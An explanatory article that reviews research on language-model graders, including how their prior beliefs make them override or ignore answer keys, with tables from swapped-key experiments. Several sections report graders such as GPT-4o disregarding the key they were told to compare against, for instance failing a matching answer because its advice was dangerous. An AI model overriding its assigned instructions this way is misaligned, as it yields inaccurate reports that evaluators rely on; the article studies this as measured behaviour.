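# How a language model's prior beliefs affect the grades it gives

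## How a language model grades, and where its beliefs enter

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Developers compare language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks, and many benchmarks now require answers in free prose. A simple program cannot mark these answers by comparing strings, and human markers are slow and expensive, so developers commonly use another language model as the grader. The grader receives the question and a candidate answer. It may also receive a reference answer (the answer key) or a rubric (written criteria for awarding marks). It returns a verdict, a score or a ranking.

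Most papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that Zheng and colleagues coined in 2023. They found that models such as GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026). *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Under 1% of those published before 2023 used model graders. Among those from 2025, 46% used model graders and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked the model's grades against human ones. Developers also use such grades as a training signal where no automatic check exists (Chen, Wei and colleagues, *Competence, Not Accuracy*, 2026), so the next model can learn a grader's mistakes.

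### Three grading tasks

The narrowest grading task is matching a candidate answer to a key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write it as $v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$, where the model takes a question $q$, a reference answer $r$ and a candidate answer $c$, and returns a verdict $v$. The right verdict depends only on whether $c$ agrees with $r$. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, instructs its grader to extract the final answer from a response and compare it with the key, without solving the problem or arguing for any other answer. The grader still needs knowledge to make the comparison. In the published sample output, it uses a half-angle identity to show that two different-looking trigonometric expressions are equal.

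Without an answer key, the grader has to decide whether the answer is true. The prompts for grading with and without a key can look almost identical. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), both prompts use a scale from 1 to 5 and include an instruction to ignore style and length. Without a key, the grader rates how truthful and non-misleading the answer is; with one, it rates how consistent the answer is with a reference "known to be correct". If the key is right, a good answer scores well under both prompts.

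A model can also rate the quality of an argument or a text, and it may have neither an answer key nor a fact to check. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models read a post and a challenger's reply, and judged whether the reply would change the view in the post. The researchers compared those judgments with whether the reply had changed the human poster's mind. A reply can change someone's mind even if it argues for something false.

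### Prior belief and parametric knowledge

Training leaves information in a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, the information in the prompt. A grader's prior belief is what it holds true about a question before it reads the material it grades. This belief usually comes from parametric knowledge, but it can also come from the prompt.

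"Belief" here means the answer a model gives when asked a question with no other context, and how much probability it puts on that answer. The term implies nothing about an inner life. Researchers have no agreed way to measure belief, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) acknowledges. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) presents a claim to the model and measures the probability the model assigns to the word "yes". Sun and colleagues use a stricter test, because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests. They count an answer as a belief only if the model gives it under every rewording of the question and also rejects the alternatives.

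### When a belief should count

Whether a belief ought to move a grade depends on the question the grader has to answer, and Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $H$ be the claim under judgment and $E$ the evidence in front of the grader. In odds form,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The right side of the equation is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

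Without an answer key, $H$ is "the candidate answer is true". The grader's prior belief supplies the prior odds, and ignoring it would discard most of the information the grader has.

With a key, $H$ becomes "the candidate agrees with the key", and the grader can see both. Its belief $B$ about the true answer then adds no information, so $P(H\mid r,c,B) = P(H\mid r,c)$. The belief would help if the key were hidden, because keys are mostly right and a grader that knows the subject could guess what the key contains. On a good benchmark, a grader that marks by its own beliefs can go unnoticed, since those beliefs nearly always match the key. To distinguish grading by belief from grading by the key, Lee and colleagues swapped the keys for different answers.

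Suppose a history quiz asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. The grader correctly believes it was 1989 and gives 1990 a probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A student answers 1990. Students at this level would write 1990 in 80% of cases if it were the right year and in 10% of cases if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 8. Without an answer key, the grader's posterior odds for 1990 are 8 to 49, a probability of about 14%, and it rightly rejects the answer. A grader with no information about the date that started from even odds would finish at 8 to 1, or 89%, and accept it.

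Suppose the first grader is now given a key in which the quiz-setter mistyped the year as 1990. Its job is to report whether the student's answer matches the key, and it does. The grader's belief is as true as before, but it is irrelevant to whether two dates are the same. A grader that carries its 14% over from the other task would reject this matching answer and accept "1989", which does not match.

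A grader that overrides the answer key when its belief is true will also override it when its belief is false, and whoever reads the score cannot tell which has happened. An override can correct a wrong key, and wrong keys are common. Expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public keys in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 wrong or unphysical keys among 99 of the exam's physics questions that it reviewed closely. Someone who suspects the keys can ask the grader to audit them as a separate job with a separate output.

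Real graders sometimes judge the answer's advice or the problem itself when their task is to compare the answer with the key. Sun and colleagues describe a question about whether you can treat a toothache at home, with "Yes" as the key. The candidate answer, drawn from a doctored passage, said that you can and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the instruction was to compare the answer with the key. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) had to include "DO NOT QUESTION THE GROUND TRUTH ANSWER" in its prompt because the grader otherwise disputed the problem instead of marking the student's answer.

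Deferring to the prompt is not always right. In question-answering tests by Sun and colleagues, a passage influenced GPT-5.2's answers even when the model was told to ignore it, and the model's own knowledge interfered when it was told to use only the passage. When told to answer from its own knowledge, the model was 89.2% accurate if the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% accurate if the passage plausibly contradicted it. When told to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower on passages that implausibly contradicted its knowledge than on passages that agreed with it.

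When a grader relies on its own beliefs, their value depends on how often it is right. Chen and colleagues model a grader without an answer key as one that solves the question itself and accepts any candidate answer that agrees with its solution. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers, the grader finds the right one with probability $c$, and its errors are spread evenly over the rest. Then it accepts correct candidates with probability $c$ and incorrect ones with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. With four options and a grader that is right 70% of the time, those figures are 70% and 10%, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by 7. At $c = 25\%$, both figures are 25%, and an acceptance carries no information. Acceptances are less reliable than the formula suggests if the grader and the model that wrote the answer favour the same wrong option, as models with similar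 training may well do. They are more reliable if the grader can easily check part of the answer, such as the units of a result or a single step of a proof.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had graders mark the same 4,530 answers with and without an answer key. The questions were about perovskite solar cells, and the researchers computed the correct answers from a database of device records. They scored the graders by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 0.982 to 0.557, and the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 2.3% to 30.7%. The drop is probably steeper here than it would be for common facts, because few models can have learned the median efficiency of a class of device across dozens of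 papers.

Whether a grader's own beliefs should affect a grade depends on the rubric. The grader can legitimately use them to judge factual accuracy, but its opinion of the conclusion is irrelevant to whether the reasoning is coherent or would convince a given reader. Many rubrics give only "overall quality" as the criterion, without specifying whether the grader's beliefs should count.

### Measuring a grader

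Studies of graders rely on a handful of measures:

- Accuracy is the share of the grader's verdicts that are right.
- Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts.
- Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects.
- Correlation with human ratings measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the grader's scores rise and fall with people's.
- Weighted kappa is Cohen's kappa for an ordered scale, with a heavier penalty for a disagreement of three points than for one of a single point.
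- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the grader's stated probability that an answer is correct and the outcome (1 if it is, 0 if not), so lower is better.

Agreement and correlation can each make a grader look better than it is. Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the true verdict on 84.9% of the solar-cell answers, but only 20.4% of those answers were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed on 79.6%. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error, so a grader that gives every essay one point more than the human markers do would still correlate perfectly with them.

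The choice of measure also depends on what the grader returns. Under one prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), the grader gives the probability that a careful human fact-checker would call the answer correct, which a Brier score needs. Under another, it picks one of five quality levels, which suits weighted kappa. None of these measures isolates the effect of a belief, so researchers use signal detection theory and regression for that.

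### Errors that average out and errors that do not

We can write the grade for answer $i$ as $s_i = t_i + b + e_i$, where $t_i$ is the grade it deserves, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is random noise that is as likely to be positive as negative. When grades are averaged over $n$ answers, independent noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many answers reduce it to a tenth, but the bias $b$ doesn't change. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that when the grader is biased, adding test tasks only makes the biased estimate more precise.

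When a grader marks answers right or wrong, the bias in its average score depends on the share of answers that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). If half of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 450 of the correct ones and 150 of the incorrect ones, for a score of 60%. Grading a million answers with the same mix would still give 60%. The same grader overstates any system whose true score is below 75% and understates any system above that, so the gap between good and bad systems looks smaller than it is. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the average.

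At the crossover point, wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers cancel out, so the average looks right even though many of the verdicts are wrong. Han and colleagues found this when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved passages from the literature instead of the answer key. Its grades put overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, but it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones.

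Running the grader again rarely corrects errors of this kind, because the model still has the same false belief, which biases the grade in the same direction. When Han and colleagues had 300 of the answers regraded without a key, 97.3% of the verdicts did not change.

Adding other graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. A panel of $k$ members whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ is equivalent to about $k/(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)$ independent votes. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine graders equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their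 errors were independent. The majority vote beat the best single model by 0.2 percentage points. Sentence pairs test inference more than factual knowledge, so these results do not show that shared beliefs caused the shared errors. But models that learned from much the same text probably share many factual mistakes too.

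## Grading against an answer key the grader believes is wrong

Lee and colleagues had thirteen language models grade the same answers twice, once against the original key and once against a false one. On science questions, the false key cut one grader's accuracy by almost 60 percentage points and another's by about 2.

### How the researchers built the test

The questions come from four public sets. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google, PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, SciQ contains school science questions, and FreshQA asks about both stable facts and facts that change. Lee and colleagues took 452 questions from FreshQA and 1,000 from each of the other sets.

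GPT-4o labelled each original reference answer by type, such as person, date or place. The researchers then replaced the answer in one of two ways. For a random swap, they drew another answer of the same type from the same question set. For a plausible swap, they had GPT-5 write a wrong answer that a person might give. For example, the original reference answer to a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup is Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap is Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, who kept goal for Germany at that tournament.

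Swapping the reference answer creates a reference conflict only if the grader thinks the new answer is wrong. The researchers therefore asked the graders about the replacements and discarded any that a grader endorsed. This check does not show that the grader believes the original key. GPT-4o's own answer also differed from the original key on 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions, which makes the results harder to explain.

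GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question in full sentences, one that agrees with the original key and one that agrees with the swapped key. Human reviewers checked the swaps and the candidates. With two keys and two candidates, every question yields four pairings, and each has a known right verdict:

| | Candidate agrees with original key | Candidate agrees with swapped key |
|---|---|---|
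| Grader sees original key | Correct | Incorrect |
| Grader sees swapped key | Incorrect | Correct |

All the graders used a prompt OpenAI published for its SimpleQA benchmark. The prompt's instructions are to compare a "predicted answer" with a "gold target" and reply with one of three letters, for correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of questions on which the grader gives the right verdict when it sees key $a$ and the candidate agrees with key $b$, where each letter is either $o$ (original) or $s$ (swapped). Accuracy under each key is the average over the two candidates:

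$$A_o = \frac{p_{oo} + p_{os}}{2}, \qquad A_s = \frac{p_{so} + p_{ss}}{2}$$

The reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG) is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{RPAG} = A_o - A_s$$

A grader that only compares the answer with the key scores equally well under both, so its gap is zero.

### How much accuracy the graders lost

GPT-4o graded 98.5% of the SciQ pairings correctly under the original keys and 49.8% under random swaps, about the same as a coin toss. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table gives the gap between the two accuracies, in percentage points, for eleven of the thirteen graders. The number before "B" in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and "think" marks a reasoning model, which has been trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

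| Grader | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 15.1 |
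| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Random swaps in the answer key harmed grading far more than plausible ones, although the graders disbelieved both kinds of key. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because an absurd key conflicts more strongly with what the grader knows.

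The researchers attribute the large gaps on SciQ to stable scientific facts that the models have firmly encoded. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, where replacing one person's name with another still gives a sensible answer. The way the researchers matched answer types may have widened the difference between the two datasets. Many SciQ answers are common nouns such as "volcanoes", which fit none of the listed types, so a random replacement "of the same type" could be almost any other common noun. This probably makes random keys nonsensical more often on SciQ than on PopQA.

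A grader with a small gap can still be inaccurate. Under plausible swaps on SciQ, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 64.0%, a gap of 9.2 points. GPT-4o's fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, a gap of 22.0 points, but it was more accurate than Llama under either key. Llama accepted more than half of the plausible wrong answers even when it was given the original key.

The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. With a grading prompt from earlier work by Kamalloo and colleagues, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ rose to 74.3 points. This means its accuracy under the swapped keys was at most 25.7%, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

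### Which answers they got wrong

The gap combines two errors. A grader given a false key can reject an answer that matches the key, or accept one that contradicts it. The next table shows the two cases separately for random swaps on NQ-Open, with each figure giving the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Grader | Original key: matching answer accepted | Original key: other answer rejected | Swapped key: matching answer accepted | Swapped key: other answer rejected |
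|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 98.5 | 26.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 50.3 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 92.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4 | 95.7 | 54.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99.7 | 88.1 | 74.9 | 64.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.9 | 98.1 | 50.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 99.7 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.4 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 83.6 |

Nearly all of GPT-4o's errors were rejections of answers that matched the false key. When the key was "Joyce John II", it usually marked the answer "Joyce John II" wrong. It usually rejected "Buffon" too, as that key required. The two Qwen reasoning models accepted almost every answer that matched the false key, but they also accepted many that contradicted it and agreed with the original.

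It helps to compare these figures with some idealised graders whose beliefs always agree with the original key:

- A grader that marks only by the key has a gap of 0.
- A grader that marks only by its beliefs gets every verdict wrong under a swapped key, so its gap is 100.
- A grader that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the key and its beliefs rejects everything under a swapped key. Half of those rejections are right, so its gap is 50.
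- A grader that accepts an answer if it agrees with either the key or its beliefs accepts everything under a swapped key. Half of those acceptances are right, so its gap is also 50.

On SciQ, some of the real graders come close to these extremes. Under random swaps, GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched the key and 14.5% of those that contradicted it. Its verdicts had almost no relation to whether the answer matched the key, and it behaved much like a grader that accepts an answer only if it matches both the key and the grader's own belief. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted 92.7% of the matching answers and 76.0% of the contradicting ones, so matching either the key or its belief was usually enough. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 47.1% of the matching answers and 76.9% of the contradicting ones, which is closer to grading by belief alone.

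Graders that make opposite errors can have similar RPAGs. On SciQ, GPT-4o and Qwen-3-4B-think have gaps of 48.7 and 40.0, but GPT-4o marks down systems that give the key's answer, while Qwen-3-4B-think gives credit to systems that contradict it. Signal detection analysis can distinguish a grader that is generally reluctant to accept answers from one that cannot tell whether an answer matches the key.

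### Whether belief is the cause

Lee and colleagues argue that the graders fail because they rely on parametric knowledge. To test this, they took questions that a grader had answered differently from the original key and used the grader's wrong answer as the swapped key. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared. They conclude that graders apply the procedure reliably when the key does not contradict their parametric knowledge.

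This result counts against the simplest version of their explanation, though. On these questions, the original key is the one that contradicts the grader's belief. If any contradiction were enough to make a grader override the key, accuracy should have been well below that under the swapped key when the grader used the original, but the two were nearly equal.

The results for the original keys support the same conclusion. GPT-4o rejected only about 55 of the 1,000 NQ-Open answers that matched the original key. Its own answer differed from that key on 327 questions. Even if all 55 rejections were on those questions, it would have accepted about 272 of the 327 answers, or 83%, compared with 26.8% of matching answers under random swaps. The same calculation for GPT-4.1, which disagreed with the original key on 296 questions, gives at least 96%, compared with 50.3% under random swaps.

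Some of these disagreements are slight. For example, one question asks for a word meaning separation of church and state, and the key is "separationism" while GPT-4o answered "secularism". A model that gives a wrong answer to an obscure question may also have assigned that answer little probability. The most likely explanation is that graders override a key when they are confident it is false, and mostly accept it when they would only have answered differently.

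The other tests fit this interpretation. For questions whose answer is a person, the researchers replaced the answer in the key with one of the 50 most or 50 least popular people in PopQA, ranked by Wikipedia page views. Every grader had a larger gap with the famous names. If the key lists Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, a model has plenty of information about Johnson that makes this unlikely. But it may have no information about Jeong Ji-u, the false answer given for Ramkarpal Singh's father. So the gap depends on the information the grader has about the false answer as well as the true one.

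FreshQA labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for facts that never change. A model has more reason to doubt what it knows about a fast-changing fact than about one that has been settled for decades. This comparison is weaker evidence than the swaps of famous names, because stable and fast-changing questions also differ in subject and difficulty.

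The researchers also read 50 explanations that GPT-4o wrote for its verdicts on random swaps. In one case, both the key and the candidate answer named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the key was wrong, that the candidate had repeated the error, and that the right answer was Shere Khan. It marked the candidate incorrect. In all 50 explanations, GPT-4o appealed to outside facts in this way. But the researchers had selected cases in which GPT-4o graded correctly at first and incorrectly once it had to explain its verdict, so the sample doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

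### Whether more capable graders do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the problem, which they call a fundamental limitation of current graders. Their figures support the conclusion about capacity, but only for model size. The gap for random swaps on NQ-Open is 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion. Qwen-3-30B has a larger gap than Qwen-3-4B on all four question sets.

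The conclusion doesn't hold for capability more broadly. On the same questions, the gap falls from 37.3 points for GPT-4o to 27.2 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for GPT-5. GPT-5's largest gap across all four question sets and both kinds of swap is that 2.8 points. The paper states that all the graders show substantial drops, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results.

Training in reasoning seems to account for much of the improvement. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B has a gap of 7.2 points on NQ-Open, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version, and 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3. Reasoning training narrowed the 4-billion-parameter model's gap on SciQ much less, from 44.3 points to 40.0. Size may therefore help once a model has learned to reason, although this comparison covers only two models. An instruction to reason step by step widened GPT-4o's gap on SciQ under random swaps,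 so writing out some reasoning is not enough by itself.

Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic about newer models. Their paper first appeared in June 2025, and a later revision added the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's answers were much worse when a passage contradicted what it knew, so the researchers suggest that the newest models may be more biased as graders.

But GPT-5.2 was answering questions in that experiment, not grading. The paper's direct evidence on grading comes from 50 answers, which GPT-4o and two human annotators each labelled correct, partially correct or incorrect. Cohen's kappa was 0.90 between the two humans and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each human. The prompt told GPT-4o not to fact-check and to assume that the key was correct, but GPT-4o clearly overrode the key when it failed the answer that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. With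 only 50 answers, though, a few verdicts could produce the whole difference in kappa, and kappa does not measure how many of the disagreements came from prior beliefs.

Whether GPT-5.2's difficulties would carry over to grading depends on how similar the tasks are. Sun and colleagues liken grading to answering questions from a passage. Their experiments also included a simpler task, in which the model copied out the sentence that answered the question. A conflict with the model's knowledge made little difference in that task. Checking whether a sentence names Jens Lehmann is arguably closer to copying than to answering a question. GPT-5's results with swapped keys support that view. They are the better evidence about graders, though GPT-5 is an earlier model than GPT-5.2.

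### Tests on later models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the swapped-key experiment on the frontier models of 2026. Han and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, when given the true key, reached the right verdict on 99.4% of their solar-cell answers and accepted only 0.1% of the wrong ones. But the model is unlikely to have had firm beliefs about those answers, so the keys would rarely have contradicted one.

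*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) included a small test with wrong keys. Graders marked plans for completing a task with software tools, using criteria such as which tools a plan used and in what order. A program scored the same plans by fixed rules, and the researchers measured how closely each grader agreed with it. They then replaced the key with one from a different task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the program was the same with the right and the wrong key, at 86.4% on medium tasks and 78.9% on hard ones. With the wrong key, the agreement of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was within 0.2 points of its level with no key.

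Verma and colleagues' description of Gemini's result as pure anchoring to the reference is hard to accept, because the wrong key belonged to a different task. A grader that followed it would have failed most of the good plans, and its agreement with the program would have fallen sharply. The stable figures suggest that both graders largely ignored the wrong key's content and passed plans that looked right to them. Qwen-3-4B-think treated true answers on SciQ in much the same way.

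Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found the opposite behaviour where graders had little knowledge of their own. Their graders checked single values in the requests that a model sends to software, such as the ID number of a rental car, which no model could know from training. A separate model read the full record of the task and wrote a reference that gave the expected value and its source. The researchers then changed the value in the reference to a wrong one and left the rest unchanged.

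On two of their three benchmarks, the false reference cut acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points, depending on the grader and the benchmark, and raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. It also overturned many verdicts that the grader had got right without a reference. On the third benchmark, the researchers had made the wrong values by a fixed rule, and the graders rejected nearly 90% or more of them without a reference. The false reference raised acceptance of those values by at most 20 points. These results suggest that a grader follows a false reference more readily when it has less independent reason to reject it. The largest of the four graders had 27 billion parameters, so the study does not cover frontier models.

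That would also explain why the swapped-key results look unusual compared with other work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) lists several studies in which models followed misleading information in the prompt. In one, graders moved their scores towards earlier scores they had seen, even after being told to disregard them. The paper cites Lee and colleagues' work as an exception and concludes that the effect depends on the task and the form of the information. A grader may be nearly certain who Mowgli's enemy is, but it is unlikely to have a firm belief about an essay's earlier score.

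### Whether false keys like these matter in practice

Critics can object that nobody would write such keys. If a key named Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper of the World Cup, a human marker would suspect a corrupted file and ask someone about it. The graders could not question the key, because the prompt allowed only three verdicts, all about the answer.

Lee and colleagues accept that some of their keys look implausible, but argue that a controlled conflict requires artificial keys. In their view, the grader's job is to compare the answer with the key it receives, whatever it believes, so a wrong verdict is the grader's failure even when the key is odd. They add that real keys can also conflict with a model's knowledge, because facts change over time and differ between regions, and some datasets deliberately contain counterfactual answers.

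Their reply makes a convincing case that the verdicts were wrong, but it doesn't show how often such errors would happen in ordinary use. Plausible swaps are a better guide to that, because real mistakes in answer keys tend to be believable. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o lost 8.4 to 22.0 points, depending on the question set, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3.

How much this distorts the grades also depends on which answers are being graded. In the experiment, half of the candidate answers repeated the false key. When a real key is wrong by accident, few systems will give the same wrong answer, so GPT-4o's tendency to reject answers that match a false key would seldom matter. A tendency to credit true answers that contradict the key would matter much more.

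Suppose a science benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. On those 50, a strong system gives the true answer 45 times and the key's wrong answer once. A grader that follows the key passes one of these answers. If the graders behave as they did with plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o passes about 3 and Qwen-2.5-72B about 28. Compared with a grader that follows the key, GPT-4o would raise the system's score by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen-2.5-72B by 2.7.

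The situation reverses when the keys contradict common knowledge on purpose. Some benchmarks give a model an altered document and test whether it answers from the document rather than from memory. The best systems on these benchmarks give answers that match the key but that the grader believes are false. In the plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 60.5% of such answers, so a system that got every question right would score about 60%.

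## Grading without an answer key

In Chen and colleagues' model, a grader without an answer key uses its own answer as the key, so it cannot reliably grade questions it cannot answer.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how closely a model's ability to grade answers follows its ability to answer the questions itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators graded each answer. Five of the models then acted as graders.

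In one task, the grader saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table shows how well each grader agreed with the human experts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the grader itself had answered the question correctly.

| Grader | Its own answer | No key | Own answer as key | Human-written key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
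| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

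Without a key, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts falls from 0.78 to 0.30 on questions it got wrong. A human-written key brings the agreement back up to 0.83, so most of the loss must come from GPT-4o not knowing the answers. Those questions are also harder, which might make their answers harder to mark.

Every grader did better when it first wrote out its own answer, but only on questions it could answer correctly. On the questions GPT-4o could not answer, it did worse with its own answer as the key than with no key. So a grader without a key does not rely entirely on its own answer. It can sometimes pick the better of two answers to a question it got wrong, perhaps because the worse one contains a visible slip, but it loses some of this ability once it has committed to a wrong answer. The pattern was less clear when the graders marked one answer at a time.

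Some developers have a model write the key, which brings back the same problem. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with their 40 MT-Bench questions and found 15 wrong or badly reasoned. Having humans check the key fixes much of the problem. On questions GPT-4o could answer, graders reached a kappa of 0.61 with keys that GPT-4o wrote and experts confirmed, compared with 0.69 with human-written keys and 0.46 with no key.

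### Why wrong answers get too much credit

Researchers mostly find that models grading without an answer key are too lenient. By contrast, a grader that only compared each candidate answer with its own would usually err by being too strict, because an open question has many possible wrong answers. If the grader believed one of them, it would fail every correct candidate, but it would pass a wrong candidate only if the two answers happened to match.

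In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) first tested what each grader knew about the task. They then had it grade with and without a reference answer, and varied where the reference appeared in the prompt. Across three languages, the graders tended to credit incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset that people had also marked, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts.

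The 85% is the highest figure from any setting and counts reversals in both directions, so it does not measure how often graders over-credit answers. Still, a grader's verdicts without a key can be almost useless for predicting its verdicts with one. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing a grader on a sample with reference answers before using it without them.

Models are similarly generous when they judge feedback on computer code. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project by AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and all 14 then judged the feedback. Most of them reliably accepted good feedback but seldom rejected bad feedback. A model's standing in general rankings did not predict how well it rejected bad feedback.

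One likely reason is that a grader passes an answer unless it notices something wrong with it, and a grader that doesn't know the subject notices little. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on answers to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale and varied from run to run. Its explanation is that most answers look strong when a grader sees them in isolation.

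Graders without an answer key can also reject correct answers, as Claude Opus 5.5 often did on Han and colleagues' solar-cell questions. They make this error when they rely on their own estimates of the answer.

### Mistakes the grader and the candidate share

A grader can also give a wrong answer too much credit because it believes the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

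To see what this does to grades, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for all the others. The error in a candidate's score then has two parts:

$$\text{score} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{candidate right, grader wrong})$$

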